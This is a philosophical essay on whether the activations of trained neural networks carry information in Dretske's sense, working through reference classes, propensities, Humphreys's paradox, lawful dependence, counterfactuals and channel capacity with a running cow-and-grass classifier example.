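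The theorem assumes a single distribution, from which someone can draw independent samples and check whether F holds. Every share and average in the proof refers to that distribution. Suppose one person predicts a cow with probability 0.9 when the grass unit is on, and another predicts 0.1. The procedure, properly followed, will lead us to correct the second person if the data come from the training mix and the first if they come from the reversed mix.

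Pooling the two mixes doesn't avoid the choice, because somebody has to choose the proportions of the pool, and the answer depends on them. If the mixes contribute equally, the procedure leads both people to 0.5, and if nine pictures in ten come from the training mix, it leads them to 0.82. Recording which mix each picture came from doesn't settle the question either. The two people would then agree on 0.9 for pictures from one mix and 0.1 for pictures from the other, but they would have no reason to treat either probability as the one that determines what the unit indicates.

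Even within one population, agreement on the figure of 0.9 lasts only until somebody proposes a better way to divide the pictures. Two people who both rely on the grass unit will agree, but a third person might bring a model that recognises the cows themselves and predicts 1 or 0 for every picture. Wherever this model disagrees with the other two, a count will favour it, and the procedure will move their predictions towards 0 and 1. Roth and Tolbert note that Salmon's homogeneous classes have to survive every possible subdivision, which nobody can verify with finite data. Their own method considers only the classes that people actually propose.

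## Propensities and chance in a system that has none of its own

Karl Popper thought that a probability belongs to the physical conditions that generate outcomes, rather than to a class in which someone has put those outcomes. Eagle (2004), in *Twenty-One Arguments Against Propensity Analyses of Probability*, retells one of Popper's examples. Someone throws a biased die many times, and it lands on six a quarter of the time. Once or twice in the sequence, she throws a fair die instead. If the whole sequence is the reference class, the fair die's probability of landing on six is about 1/4, although it should be 1/6. Popper's remedy was to consider only throws under the same physical conditions. He held that these conditions have a tendency, or propensity, to produce a six.

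A propensity is a disposition, like fragility. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and a die can have a propensity of 1/6 to land on six even if someone throws it only once. Eagle adds that this propensity belongs to the whole system of die, thrower and surface, not to the die alone.

In the long-run version of propensity theory, a set-up has a propensity of 1/6 to produce a six if it is disposed to produce sixes with that frequency over a long series of trials. In the single-case version, it has a tendency of strength 1/6 to produce a six on each trial.

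Dretske assigned content to individual signals, so single-case propensities seem to suit his account. But if the set-up is a trained network with a particular photograph at its input, its propensity to turn the grass unit on is either 1 or 0. Any other value requires a larger set-up that also includes whatever supplies the photographs.

### Humphreys's paradox

Propensities also seem to run in only one direction. Humphreys gives the example of influenza in *Some Considerations on Conditional Chances*. Someone who has spent time with a sick person has some propensity to fall ill. It is much less clear that someone who is ill today has a propensity to have met that person last week. Yet standard probability theory allows both conditional probabilities and relates them by Bayes' theorem.

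Humphreys turned this oddity into a contradiction. A source sometimes sends a photon to a half-silvered mirror, which lets some photons through and reflects the rest. Let I be the event that a photon reaches the mirror, and T the later event that it passes through. At the start, the set-up might have these propensities:

Pr(I) = 0.5

Pr(T | I) = 0.8

Pr(T | not I) = 0

Humphreys adds the principle that a later event makes no difference to the propensity for an earlier one, so Pr(I | T) = Pr(I) = 0.5. But according to Bayes' theorem,

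Pr(I | T) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5) = 1.

The multiplication rule fails too. It requires Pr(I and T) to equal both Pr(T | I) × Pr(I), which is 0.4, and Pr(I | T) × Pr(T), which is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The contradiction arises whenever Pr(I) is strictly between 0 and 1 and Pr(T | I) is above 0.

One could give the backward propensity a different value. If a propensity measures causal influence, and causes never work backwards, Pr(I | T) is 0. If it describes the situation when T happens, Pr(I | T) is 0 or 1, because by then the photon has either reached the mirror or failed to. Humphreys argues that both rules also conflict with Bayes' theorem.

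### Loewer's argument against Dretske

The one-way direction of propensities is also why Loewer denies that they can supply Dretske's probabilities. Dretske's definition needs the probability of fuel given the position of a fuel gauge's needle, but the gauge's propensities run from the fuel to the needle. Propensities otherwise seem to be what Dretske wants, because they are objective and come from physical mechanisms.

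We can see how serious this is by applying each of the three rules to a fuel gauge that never errs. The car's tank contains fuel, though that wasn't certain beforehand.

| Rule for the propensity of an earlier condition given a later event | Pr(fuel given the reading) | What follows from Dretske's definition |
|---|---|---|
| The later event makes no difference | The same as without the reading, so below 1 | The reading does not carry the information that there is fuel |
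| The later event has no causal influence | 0 | The reading does not carry the information that there is fuel |
| The matter is already settled | 1 | Any later event, even a sneeze in the next car, carries the information that there is fuel |

So the definition either denies that a perfect gauge carries information or grants information to everything that happens afterwards.

### Propensities of a larger set-up

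David Miller and McCurdy, philosophers whom Humphreys discusses, avoid the contradiction by considering what the whole set-up tends to produce from the start. Pr(I | T) is then the propensity to produce both I and T divided by the propensity to produce T, or 0.4 / 0.4 = 1, as Bayes' theorem requires. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz similarly gives each set-up its own probabilities, which obey the usual rules. For example, the probability that a die lands on two, given that it lands on an even number, is (1/6) / (1/2) = 1/3, and calculating this doesn't require assuming that landing on an even number makes the die land on two.

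Humphreys replies with a radioactive source inside a spherical detector that misses some particles but is shielded from all other radiation. Because decay is random, he argues, nothing in the source beforehand connects a later detection with an emission, so the detection should leave the propensity for an emission unchanged. Miller and McCurdy reasonably answer that, however random the decay, in every future the set-up can produce, any detection follows an emission, so their ratio is 1.

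His other objection is that this approach preserves the mathematics by abandoning the idea of a conditional propensity. The photon's passing through the mirror has no tendency to produce its earlier arrival, and the conditional probability is only one ordinary propensity divided by another. This objection matters less to Dretske than to someone who wants every probability to be a tendency, because Dretske needs an objective value for the probability of fuel given the reading and could accept a ratio.

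Donald Gillies instead uses long-run propensities. In an example he discusses, one machine makes 800 frisbees a day, 1% of them defective, and a second makes 200, 2% of them defective, so the first makes 8 defective frisbees and the second makes 4. If someone picks a frisbee at random and finds that it is defective, the probability that the first machine made it is 8/12, or 2/3. Gillies takes this to mean that if we repeated the procedure every day and counted only the days when the frisbee picked was defective, the first machine would have made it on about two thirds of them. Humphreys accepts that this is objective, but complains that it brings back the reference class, which propensities were supposed to make unnecessary.

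*Propensities and pragmatism* traces the paradox to the assumption that propensities are probabilities, and returns instead to Charles Peirce's older idea of probabilistic dispositions. This may well be the right view of propensities, but informational semantics would still need a source for its inverse probabilities.

The ratio of propensities is the most useful of these replies for Dretske, but it requires a set-up that produces the fuel as well as the reading. That set-up must include drivers and their habits of filling the tank or, for the grass unit, farmers, cows and photographers. It is far from obvious that these make up one set-up with stable tendencies, as a die and a table do.

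### Removing the inverse probabilities from mutual information

Dretske held that communication theory makes sense only if we can speak of the probability of a condition given a signal. If so, Shannon's theory has the same problem as his own. Hilmi Demir replied that mutual information doesn't need inverse probabilities at all. For a source S and a received signal R, it has two equivalent forms:

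I(S; R) = H(S) − H(S | R) = H(R) − H(R | S).

The first form uses the probability of each source state given the signal. The second uses only the overall probability of each signal and its probability given the source state. This forward probability can be a propensity, since it runs from cause to effect.

The philosophers Jonathan Cohen and Aaron Meskin, who define information by what would have happened otherwise instead of by probabilities, concede the point about the formula. They object that mutual information is symmetric and so cannot be the basis of content. A fuel gauge's needle carries exactly as much mutual information about the fuel as the fuel carries about the needle, but only the needle is supposed to be about anything. Requiring content to concern the cause and not the effect would add a condition about causation that is not in the formula.

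Demir's version also depends on the source more than it appears to. Shannon's noisy line transmitted 0.919 bits per symbol when the source sent 0s and 1s equally often. If the source sends a 1 only once in a thousand symbols, H(R | S) stays at 0.081 bits, but H(R) drops from 1 bit to 0.087 and the mutual information drops to about 0.006 bits. The overall probability of a signal is an average of the forward probabilities, weighted by how common each source state is. By Bayes' theorem, those weights and the forward probabilities also determine the inverse probabilities, so the second form implies the inverse probabilities even though they don't appear in it.

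In a deterministic network, even the forward term disappears. If X is the complete input and T is an activation or readout, X determines T, so H(T | X) = 0 and

I(X; T) = H(T).

In a deterministic network, the mutual information between the inputs and the activations equals the entropy of the activations, and their distribution comes entirely from the inputs. In all four mixes of the cow-and-grass example, half the pictures turn the grass unit on, so the unit carries 1 bit of information about the picture. If only one picture in a hundred showed grass, the unit would carry 0.081 bits, even though the network would be the same.

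For cows, the forward term remains, but P(on | cow) is only the share of photographed cows that stand on grass. If that share is anyone's propensity, it is the propensity of farmers and photographers to put cows on grass and photograph them there. Demir's rewriting therefore turns a question about the signal into a question about whether the source of the inputs has objective chances.

### Chance in a deterministic world

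The source may be deterministic too, at least for practical purposes. In *Philosophical Papers Volume II*, which reprints his essay *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, Lewis held that a deterministic world contains no chances other than 0 and 1, and neither does a deterministic enclave within a chancy world. A trained network is very nearly such an enclave. Lewis accepted that people in a deterministic world could still find it useful to assign a coin toss a probability of 1/2, but he regarded this as counterfeit chance because it depends on how they group the possible causes.

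Part of the disagreement is about words. *A Modest Proposal About Chance* (2011) reserves "chance" for the probabilities of quantum mechanics, while noting that others use it for any objective probability. Loewer (2004), in *David Lewis's Humean Theory of Objective Chance*, says that both statistical mechanics and quantum mechanics posit objective chances. Statistical mechanics explains heat and pressure by the motions of many particles. In its classical form these motions are deterministic, but the theory still assigns an extremely high probability to an ice cube melting in warm water.

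Loewer makes room for such probabilities by modifying Lewis's own theory of laws, the best-system account. On this account, the laws of nature are the principles of the best summary of everything that ever happens, meaning the one that best balances simplicity and informativeness. A summary of a deterministic world could list just the laws of motion, but Loewer points out that adding a probability distribution over the world's initial conditions makes it far more informative and only slightly more complicated. If the best summary includes this distribution, the probabilities that follow from it are objective, even though nothing happens at random.

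This answers Lewis's point about enclaves, because a network's activations could get their chances from outside it. A distribution over the initial conditions of the universe implies a probability that a photograph shows a cow, given that the unit is on and given any description of how the photograph came about. Nobody could calculate that probability, and it would differ depending on whether the description says the photographer is a farmer or a tourist on a beach. Loewer's theory makes both probabilities objective but doesn't settle which one determines what the unit indicates.

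### A roulette wheel and a road to the beach

Some deterministic devices produce nearly the same frequencies however people start them. Henri Poincaré explained why using a roulette wheel, and Michael Strevens has since built a theory of probability in deterministic systems on Poincaré's idea. The idea is called the method of arbitrary functions because the starting conditions can have almost any smooth distribution.

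Suppose a wheel has 36 equal sectors, alternately red and black, with a fixed pointer beside it. The wheel always starts from the same position, and the strength of the push determines how far it turns, between 10 and 20 full turns. A new sector reaches the pointer every 1/36 of a turn, so the range of possible distances divides into 360 thin bands that alternate between ending on red and ending on black.

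If every distance is equally likely, the probability of red is 0.5. Suppose instead that the player tends to push hard, so that the probability density rises in a straight line from zero at 10 turns to its highest value at 20. In each pair of bands, the one further along is then slightly more likely. If that band is black, the probability of red falls, but only to 0.4986. With twice as many sectors, it would be 0.4993. The effect is small because the bands are so thin that the density hardly changes from one to the next.

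The method works only if the distribution is smooth on the scale of the bands. Someone who could control the wheel to within a small fraction of a sector could get red every time. Because people can't do this, casinos don't need to know much about how their staff spin the wheel.

Unlike the wheel's probabilities, the grass unit's probability of being on depends heavily on how its inputs are distributed. A photographer stops somewhere on a road that leads from an Alpine pasture to a beach, with grass along the first half and sand along the second. If she is equally likely to stop anywhere, the unit is on with probability 0.5. If she prefers the beach, and the density rises in a straight line from zero at the pasture to its highest value at the sea, the probability is 0.25. If she prefers the pasture to the same degree, it is 0.75. These distributions are as smooth as the wheel's, but the places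 that turn the unit on form one long stretch of road instead of 180 thin bands, so even a gradual preference makes a large difference.

P(cow | on) is no more stable. The training mix and the reversed mix differ in how often people photograph cows on grass and grass without cows, though neither distribution is jagged. The cows would behave more like the sectors of the wheel if a drone flew over a pasture with cows scattered all over it and took pictures automatically. The share of pictures with cows would then depend very little on exactly when the camera started. But photographers look for cows or wait for them to leave, and the roulette player lacks that kind of fine control. Even the drone's share would still depend on how many cows were in the pasture.

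More generally, the method cannot help here because a readout whose probability is nearly the same under almost any smooth distribution of pictures carries almost no information about the features we care about. Suppose a readout behaved like the wheel, for example because it depended on the last digit of each pixel's brightness. It would be on about half the time under almost any smooth distribution. If the pictures with cows and the pictures without cows each form a smooth distribution, the readout would be on about half the time in both groups. It would therefore carry almost no information about cows, just as the colour under the pointer carries almost none about whether the player pushed hard.

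The method is more useful when applied to the source of the inputs. If the inputs come from something like a roulette wheel, a network can indicate conditions whose probabilities are already fixed.

### Networks trained on a known random generator

One example of a hidden Markov model is a program that writes a stream of As and Bs and has two hidden modes. In mode 1 it writes A with probability 0.8, and in mode 2 with probability 0.2. It is equally likely to start in either mode, and after each letter it switches modes with probability 0.1.

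If the first letter is A, the probability that the program was in mode 1 when it wrote the letter is 0.8. Allowing for a possible switch, the probability that it is in mode 1 for the second letter is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If the second letter is also A, Bayes' theorem gives

P(mode 1 | A, A) = (0.74 × 0.8) / (0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2) ≈ 0.92.

The posterior is the probability of a hidden state given the letters so far. It is an inverse probability, but the program's forward probabilities determine its value.

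Shai and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in Their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers to predict the next token in sequences from generators of this kind. One generator had three hidden states and three tokens. A posterior over the hidden states is three numbers that add up to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The points for all possible histories form a fractal.

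The training data contained only the tokens, not the hidden states or the posteriors. After training, the researchers recorded the network's activations and used linear regression to find the weighted sums that best matched the correct posteriors. Plotting the results showed the fractal, which had emerged gradually during training.

A network that predicts the next token might need to encode only next-token probabilities, so the researchers also used a generator for which this would not be enough. It repeatedly writes two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they are the same. Before each random bit, 0 and 1 are equally likely, but what comes after the first random bit differs from what comes after the second. The activations distinguished posteriors that give the same next-token probabilities, though the researchers had to combine activations from several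 layers to recover the full pattern for this generator.

A later paper, *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski et al., 2025), examines how networks arrive at these encodings and focuses on single-layer transformers. The correct calculation updates the posterior one token at a time, but a transformer's attention mechanism combines earlier tokens in parallel. Piotrowski and colleagues found that the first layer therefore carries out a restricted version of the calculation, whose geometry they could predict in detail, and that further layers refine it. So an activation in an early layer may encode something other than the correct posterior.

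In *Transformers Learn Factored Representations* (2026), Shai and colleagues used generators made of several parts. When the parts were conditionally independent, the networks encoded each one in its own set of directions at right angles to the others, which takes far fewer dimensions than encoding every combination. Early in training, the networks tended to use this arrangement even when the parts were not quite independent and doing so made their predictions less accurate.

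These experiments are the best case for a propensity reading. The generator is a repeatable set-up that produces both the hidden states and the tokens, so the posterior is a ratio of the generator's propensities, as on Miller's view. The posterior's value does not depend on which sequences are in the training set, and it is fixed before anyone interprets the network. The random numbers usually come from a deterministic program too, but the program scrambles its starting number so thoroughly that it works much like a roulette wheel. Even Höltgen and Williamson accept talk of a true distribution for such programs.

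The objectivity comes from the design of the experiment, though, and doesn't depend on what the regression found. If an activation identifies the letters A, A, the probability of mode 1 given that activation is 0.92 even in an untrained network. Training changes how easily one can extract that figure. The figure also depends on the program that generates the sequences. If we feed the same trained network sequences from a program that switches modes half the time, the letters A, A make the probability of mode 1 only 0.8. The network still produces the same activation, so if that activation encoded 0.92 before, it still does.

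Natural text has no known generator, and the many kinds of writers who produce it may not form a single set-up with stable propensities. Even very good predictions of their words would not determine the probabilities of the conditions that produced the text. Suppose both modes of the two-mode program wrote A with probability 0.5. The output would be exactly like that of a program with only one mode, and no one could tell from any amount of it how often the program was in mode 1.

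The same goes for the writer's six-year-old daughter. Two groups of people could produce the same texts with the same frequencies, even if the daughters were mostly real in one group and mostly invented in the other. The same training on either group's texts would then produce the same network.

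## Lawful dependence in place of probability

In a note to his 1981 book, Dretske offered a way to avoid the dispute about what the probabilities are. He explained that by a conditional probability of 1 he meant that a law connects the two kinds of event and prevents the signal from occurring when s is not F. Scarantino treats the note as a second definition of information and restates it without probabilities. In his version, r carries the information that s is F exactly when a law guarantees that r would have been absent if s had not been F. Philosophers call this nomic dependence. On this reading, a fuel gauge carries information because of how floats, wires and needles work, and nobody has to count cases or choose a population.

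Coincidences are easier to handle with lawful dependence than with frequencies. A law connects the dialling of Dretske's number with the ringing of his phone, so the ringing carries the information that someone has called him, but no law connects the two telephone calls that happened to coincide. His other example is a thermometer that reads 72°F in a room at 72°F, while a room elsewhere is at the same temperature. The reading would have been different if the thermometer's own room had been warmer or colder, but not if the other room had been, so it carries information only about its own room.

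The nomic reading also changes the theory by removing the receiver's knowledge, k, as Scarantino points out. The empty third shell in the shell game therefore no longer carries the information that the nut is under the fourth, because no law prevents the third shell from being empty when the nut is under the first.

Scarantino mainly objects that requiring a law makes an already strict definition stricter. If laws hold at all times and places and mention no particular objects, very few of the signals that people and animals rely on depend on their sources by law. Dretske relaxed the requirement in 1988, asking only for some condition, "lawful or otherwise", that explains why the correlation persists.

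### Which failures count

The pointer of a voltmeter depends on the voltage only as long as the spring keeps its stiffness and the wires keep their resistance. Springs weaken and break, and a prankster could interfere with the instrument. Dretske argues that if we counted every such possibility, no reading would carry information. He therefore assigns these failures a probability of 0 and calls the circumstances we hold fixed in this way channel conditions. He compares this with calling a refrigerator empty even though it always contains molecules, because molecules are not the kind of thing we count.

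This 0 is not an estimate of how often springs break. A repair shop could probably give us that figure, and it would be above 0. We also can't set aside a possibility just because it is unlikely. In another of Dretske's examples, someone sees Jimmy come through the door, but Jimmy has a twin, Johnny, who rarely comes home so early. As long as it could be Johnny, the person doesn't have the information that it is Jimmy. Johnny is what philosophers call a relevant alternative, and a broken spring normally is not.

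It is hard to say which possibilities can be ignored. Dretske took it for granted that a ringing doorbell's wires were intact and that no demon was pressing the button. Scarantino replies that even if we grant him this, children sometimes ring and run away, and this possibility is too ordinary to ignore and brings the probability of a visitor, given the ring, below 1.

Dretske admits that deciding what is stable enough to hold fixed is partly arbitrary or pragmatic. He does not see this as an objection, because he thinks the same is true of our concept of knowledge. This is a fair defence of a theory of knowledge, but the pragmatic element is harder to reconcile with the claim that information existed before there were minds. Without anyone's purposes, it is unclear why the possibility of a broken spring should matter less than the possibility of a twin brother.

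Dretske's strict rule depends on only one feature of a network's input distribution, its support. Giving a possibility a probability of 0 removes it from the support. So if we replace probabilities with laws, we no longer need to know how common different inputs are, but we still have to decide which ones are possible.

### From the world to the input, and from the input to the activation

Suppose a camera photographs a pasture and a network processes the photograph. The light from the pasture determines the pixel values, and the pixel values determine an activation in the network. The activation depends by law on the pasture only if both of these relations hold.

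The link from input to activation is about as dependable as any theory of information could require, because the weights determine an activation for every input, including inputs nobody has tried. To find out what the grass unit would have done with a different picture, we can change the picture and run the network again. We can't replay the moment when an animal gave an alarm call in this way.

It is less obvious what kind of fact this link is. Given the weights, it is a necessary fact of arithmetic that f assigns the value t to the input x. But an activation is also a physical state of a chip, and the chip has only a disposition to produce the numbers that arithmetic specifies. It may fail if it overheats or stray radiation flips a bit in its memory. Neither the arithmetical fact nor the disposition is a law in Scarantino's sense, since both concern one set of weights. The laws are those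 of semiconductor physics, and the disposition follows from them and from how engineers built and programmed the chip.

For most purposes, it doesn't matter whether we describe the network as arithmetic or as hardware. A fuel gauge also relies on general laws and a particular arrangement of parts, and nobody denies that it carries information because of this. Dretske's 1988 wording covers both cases, because the stored weights explain why pictures of grass keep turning the unit on. The choice does affect whether we need channel conditions, because arithmetic has no exceptions, while a chip gives the right numbers only if its power supply and memory are working properly. The hardware description is more accurate, since the signal is a physical state, but such failures are rare and hardly anyone would mind ignoring them.

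A more serious limitation is that the weights guarantee dependence in only one direction. They ensure that a given picture with grass turns the unit on. The unit carries the information that there is grass only if, in addition, no picture without grass turns it on. The weights determine whether each picture turns the unit on, but whether this condition holds depends on which pictures we include.

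The network contributes nothing to the link between the world and the input. For photographs, the laws of optics provide part of that link by connecting pixel values with the light that reaches the lens. But someone can photograph a plastic cow, and software can generate a picture without any scene behind it. Written prompts lack even this partial link, since no law of nature prevents a woman without children from typing that her daughter is six. An activation can therefore depend lawfully on the words of a prompt without depending lawfully on the facts they describe.

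### What would have happened without the cow

Scarantino's restatement of the nomic reading contains a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if things had been different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) notes that such statements are basic to many fields and still raise deep unanswered questions. As Scarantino explains, Jonathan Cohen and Aaron Meskin keep the counterfactual and drop the law. In their theory, a signal r carries information about s's being F when both are actual and

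if s had not been F, r would not have occurred.

They also require that s could have failed to be F, since otherwise every signal would carry information about every necessary truth.

Philosophers usually assess a counterfactual by considering possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. They ask what happens in the worlds that make the "if" clause true and otherwise differ least from ours. Dretske had used a similar idea in *Conclusive Reasons*, an earlier paper on knowledge, where he counted R as a conclusive reason for P if R is false in the nearby worlds where P is false.

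An instrument does not have to be perfect, because only the nearest alternatives matter. When the tank has fuel and the needle of the fuel gauge that sometimes sticks is moving freely, the needle would have dropped to zero if the tank had been empty. The reading therefore carries the information that there is fuel, although by Dretske's original definition it does not.

Suppose the grass unit is on for a single photograph of a cow on a pasture. If the cow had not been there, the photograph would presumably have shown the same pasture without it. The unit would still have been on, so it carries no information about the cow. If the pasture had been bare sand, the unit would have been off, so it does carry information about the grass. These conclusions do not depend on how common each kind of picture is, so they are the same in all four mixes, including the perfect sample, where every picture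 that turns the unit on shows a cow.

But suppose that the photographer visits pastures only to photograph cows. If there had been no cows that day, she would have gone to the beach, her photograph would have shown sand, and the unit would have been off. The counterfactual is now true, so the unit carries information about the cow. The table compares the results for her photograph.

| Mix | P(cow given on) | Information that there is a cow, by Dretske's original definition | Information about the cow, if the nearest cow-free picture shows grass | Information about the cow, if it shows sand |
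|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training mix | 0.9 | No | No | Yes |
| Even mix | 0.5 | No | No | Yes |
| Reversed mix | 0.1 | No | No | Yes |
| Perfect sample | 1 | Yes | No | Yes |

The "yes" for the reversed mix is surprising. Nine out of ten pictures that turn the unit on in that mix show no cow, perhaps because most of them come from people who photograph golf courses. But the unit still carries information about the cow in this photographer's picture, because without the cow she would have been at the beach.

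Defenders of the counterfactual theory could rule out the beach. To choose the nearest world, we usually keep the past as it was until shortly before the event and then make a small change. In this case, the photographer has already arrived at the pasture, and the cow wanders behind a hedge. This method excludes revising her plans for the day, which philosophers call backtracking.

Some ordinary signals, however, seem to need backtracking. Dretske observes that a barometer depends on atmospheric conditions and therefore, indirectly, on the coming weather. Suppose a barometer falls at noon and a storm arrives at four. If we keep the past fixed until just before four and then remove the storm, the barometer will still have fallen, which implies that it carries no information about the storm. To correctly conclude that it does, we have to reason that without a storm the pressure would not have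 dropped at noon. The same sort of reasoning leads from the missing cow to the photographer's plans, and so to the beach.

One could allow the step backwards when a law supports it, as with air pressure, but not when it relies on somebody's habits. This would probably give the right results in both cases, but it would restore the law that Cohen and Meskin had dropped. Without such a principle, whether to allow the step depends on which similarities between worlds we consider important, and Lewis accepted that this varies with context and interest.

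Part of the reference-class problem therefore remains. We no longer need to know how common each kind of picture is, and each photograph can have its own nearest alternatives. But we still have to decide which cow-free pictures could have been taken in the circumstances and which of them is nearest, and whether the unit carries information about cows depends on what we decide.

Loewer had already proposed the conditional "if r is R, then s must have been F", which runs from the signal to the source. If the grass unit is on, there must have been grass, but there need not have been a cow, since an empty pasture would also turn the unit on. Loewer's test can be more demanding than Cohen and Meskin's. For example, the unit might also respond to artificial turf. On an Alpine pasture, the nearest alternative to grass may be bare rock, so the unit would have been off without the grass, as Cohen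 and Meskin require. But if artificial turf is a possibility at all, the unit being on doesn't mean there must have been grass.

Loewer's conditional also requires us to reason backwards from the activation to the earlier scene, so we need to know when such backtracking is legitimate. Dantas proposes that it is reasonable when the state of affairs we suppose transmits less information about some past event than the actual state of affairs does. That may be a good account of backtracking, but anyone who uses Loewer's conditional to define information cannot rely on it, because the definition would then be circular.

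Critics of Cohen and Meskin have also used the shell game against them. If the nut had not been under the fourth shell, it might have been under the first, and the third would still have been empty. On their theory, then, the empty third shell seems not to carry the information that the nut is under the fourth, even though the players find this out by seeing that the third is empty. A defender can reply that the players learn where the nut is from all three empty shells together, so no single shell has to carry that information.

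### Pictures altered to fool a classifier

Changing a picture's pixels too slightly for a person to notice can make an image classifier give the wrong label. Such pictures are a good test for these theories because they show that a signal can occur without its usual cause even when the network has not malfunctioned.

So far the grass unit has been on exactly when there is grass in the picture. Suppose instead that, as can happen with a real classifier, someone alters a picture of a beach so that the unit turns on. On the nomic reading, if the altered picture counts as possible, no law prevents the unit from being on without grass. The unit then never carries the information that there is grass, even for ordinary photographs of pastures. This was already true before anyone made the altered picture, because the network would have responded to it in the same way.

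Dretske could reply that the absence of tampering is a channel condition. This seems sensible for a camera that counts grazing animals on a remote hillside, but much less so for a filter that people are trying to get past. The same unit, with the same weights, would then carry the information that there is grass if used in the camera but not if used in the filter.

Unlike a broken spring, which changes how the voltmeter works, an altered picture leaves the network unchanged. If the channel begins at the network's input, the altered picture is just another input, and nothing in the channel has gone wrong. The alteration counts as interference only if the channel begins further back, at the beach, and a picture that software generated from nothing has no beach behind it. So we have to decide where the source ends and the channel begins before we can decide what to hold fixed.

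We also have to hold the condition fixed consistently. Jäger (2004), in *Skepticism, Information, and Closure*, argues that Dretske's probabilities have an unwelcome consequence. Suppose that seeing a zebra makes it certain that the animal is a zebra, and therefore certain that it is not a cleverly painted mule. If there was some chance of a painted mule beforehand, Dretske's definition implies that the sight of the animal carries the information that it is not one. But Dretske denied that we can learn such things just by looking.

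The same argument applies to the grass unit. Suppose one picture in a thousand is an altered beach, but we ignore this when we calculate that the probability of grass is 1 given that the unit is on. The unit would then carry the information that the picture is not an altered beach, although altered beaches turn it on too. To avoid this, we have to give altered beaches a probability of 0 both before and after the unit turns on. The unit then doesn't carry that information, because it was already certain that the picture was not an altered beach, and so the second line of Dretske's definition is not satisfied.

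Jäger thinks Dretske can't take this way out, because Dretske concedes to the sceptic that we can't be certain such possibilities are false. But in his summary of the book, Dretske considers the possibility that a man hallucinates an entire football game, and sets its probability at 0. The two positions are hard to reconcile, and the second fits his theory better.

The counterfactual theory works better for most altered pictures. If an ordinary photograph of a pasture had shown no grass, it would most likely have shown rock or soil, rather than being an altered picture of a beach. The unit would then have been off, so it carries information about the grass. When the input is the altered picture of the beach, the unit carries no information about grass, because there isn't any. It does carry information about the alteration, since the unit would have been off without it.

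These results assume that we measure nearness by how much the picture's history would have to change. If we measured it by how much the pixels would have to change, the nearest picture without grass might well look exactly like grass, such as a close-up of good artificial turf, and the unit might have stayed on. Even if we measure by history, the nearest alternative to grass can be turf. In a stadium whose owners nearly chose artificial turf, the unit would have been on without grass, so it carries no information about grass there, even when the grass is real.

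### Capacity and distributions set by an experimenter

It would be simpler to have a measure that needs no natural distribution of inputs at all. Shannon's theory contains a candidate. The capacity of a channel is the largest mutual information that any input distribution can produce:

C = max I(X; T), taken over all distributions of X.

In a deterministic network I(X; T) equals H(T), and entropy is highest when all the outputs are equally likely. If the network can reach n different outputs, then

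C = log₂ n.

The grass unit has two possible outputs, so its capacity is 1 bit. A classifier that outputs one of 1,000 labels has a capacity of about 10 bits, provided that each label has at least one input that produces it.

Capacity measures how many different inputs a system could distinguish if someone chose those inputs as well as possible. This helps an engineer design a code, but it doesn't tell us what the outputs indicate. Dretske uses the same logarithm in an example where eight employees choose one of themselves at random for an unpleasant job, which generates log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A reliable memo naming Herman gives the employer 3 bits, and so would one naming Barbara. Similarly, a unit that is on when there is sand, or one that is on when the first pixel's brightness is even, has the same 1-bit capacity as the grass unit.

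Capacity also depends on which inputs we choose to count as possible, because n is the number of outputs those inputs can produce. If the network only receives pictures of grass, the unit can produce only one output, so its capacity is log₂ 1 = 0.

We could instead calculate the capacity of the longer channel from cows to the unit by varying how common cows are, while keeping fixed the probability that the unit is on when there is a cow and when there is not. These probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 in the training mix, which gives a capacity of 0.531 bits, and both are 0.5 in the even mix, which gives a capacity of 0. They come from the habits of farmers and photographers, so the capacity still depends on the natural distribution.

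For other measures, an experimenter sets the inputs. One of these, effective information, is the mutual information between input and output when every possible input is equally likely. If the possible inputs are the four kinds of picture in the cow-and-grass example, this produces the even mix, in which the unit has 1 bit of information about the kind of picture and none about cows.

But "equally likely" depends on how we divide the possibilities. If we split grass without cows into golf courses, lawns and meadows, there are six kinds of picture, and four of them turn the unit on. The effective information falls to 0.918 bits. The probability of a cow is now 1/4 when the unit is on and 1/2 when it is off, so the unit carries about 0.044 bits of information about cows. If we instead treat every arrangement of pixels as equally likely, nearly all the pictures look like static.

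Intervening on one thing at a time is more informative. Suppose an experimenter tosses a coin for each picture to decide whether to edit a cow in or out, and leaves the background alone. Half the backgrounds show grass in all four mixes, so the unit is on half the time whether or not there is a cow, and its mutual information with the cows is 0 bits in every mix. If she instead tosses a coin to choose between grass and sand, the unit's mutual information with the grass is 1 bit. With a biased coin, the information about cows would still be 0, and the information about grass would fall below 1 bit but stay above 0 as long as both backgrounds sometimes occurred.

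This measure is the best of these for studying the network, because it separates what affects the unit from what accompanies grass in the pictures. It matches the counterfactual theory when the nearest cow-free picture shows the same pasture, and the experimenter specifies that comparison explicitly. But it doesn't show that photographers would have made the same change, so it can't establish whether the unit indicates cows in their pictures.

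The score also doesn't single out grass as what the unit is about. The experimenter could leave the field alone and toss a coin to decide which of two stored pictures, one of grass and one of sand, to send down the camera's cable. She would again get 1 bit, this time about the signal in the cable. The unit depends on the grass, the light, the sensor and the cable, and a high score for one of them doesn't rule out a high score for the others. We also can't tell from the score whether the unit makes a mistake when the altered beach picture turns it on. It does if it is about grass, but not if it is about whatever pattern of pixels turns it on, and the score is 1 bit in both cases.

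## Whether training-data frequencies can supply lawlike regularities

The grass unit's weights determine how it responds to any picture, including pictures nobody has taken. If the unit also carries information about cows, something outside the network has to connect grass with cows. The training data are an obvious candidate because the network learned from them. In the training mix of the cow-and-grass example, 450 of the 500 photographs that turn the unit on show a cow.

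The following argument implies that such counts are not enough:

1. A readout carries information about a condition only if a lawlike regularity connects the two, meaning one that would also hold in cases that did not occur.
2. The network supplies only the link from the input to the readout.
3. The rest of the regularity must therefore hold among the inputs and the conditions behind them.
4. Training data supply only frequencies, in a finite set of inputs that somebody selected.
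5. Frequencies in such a set need not hold in cases outside it.
6. Training frequencies therefore do not, by themselves, make a readout carry information about a condition.

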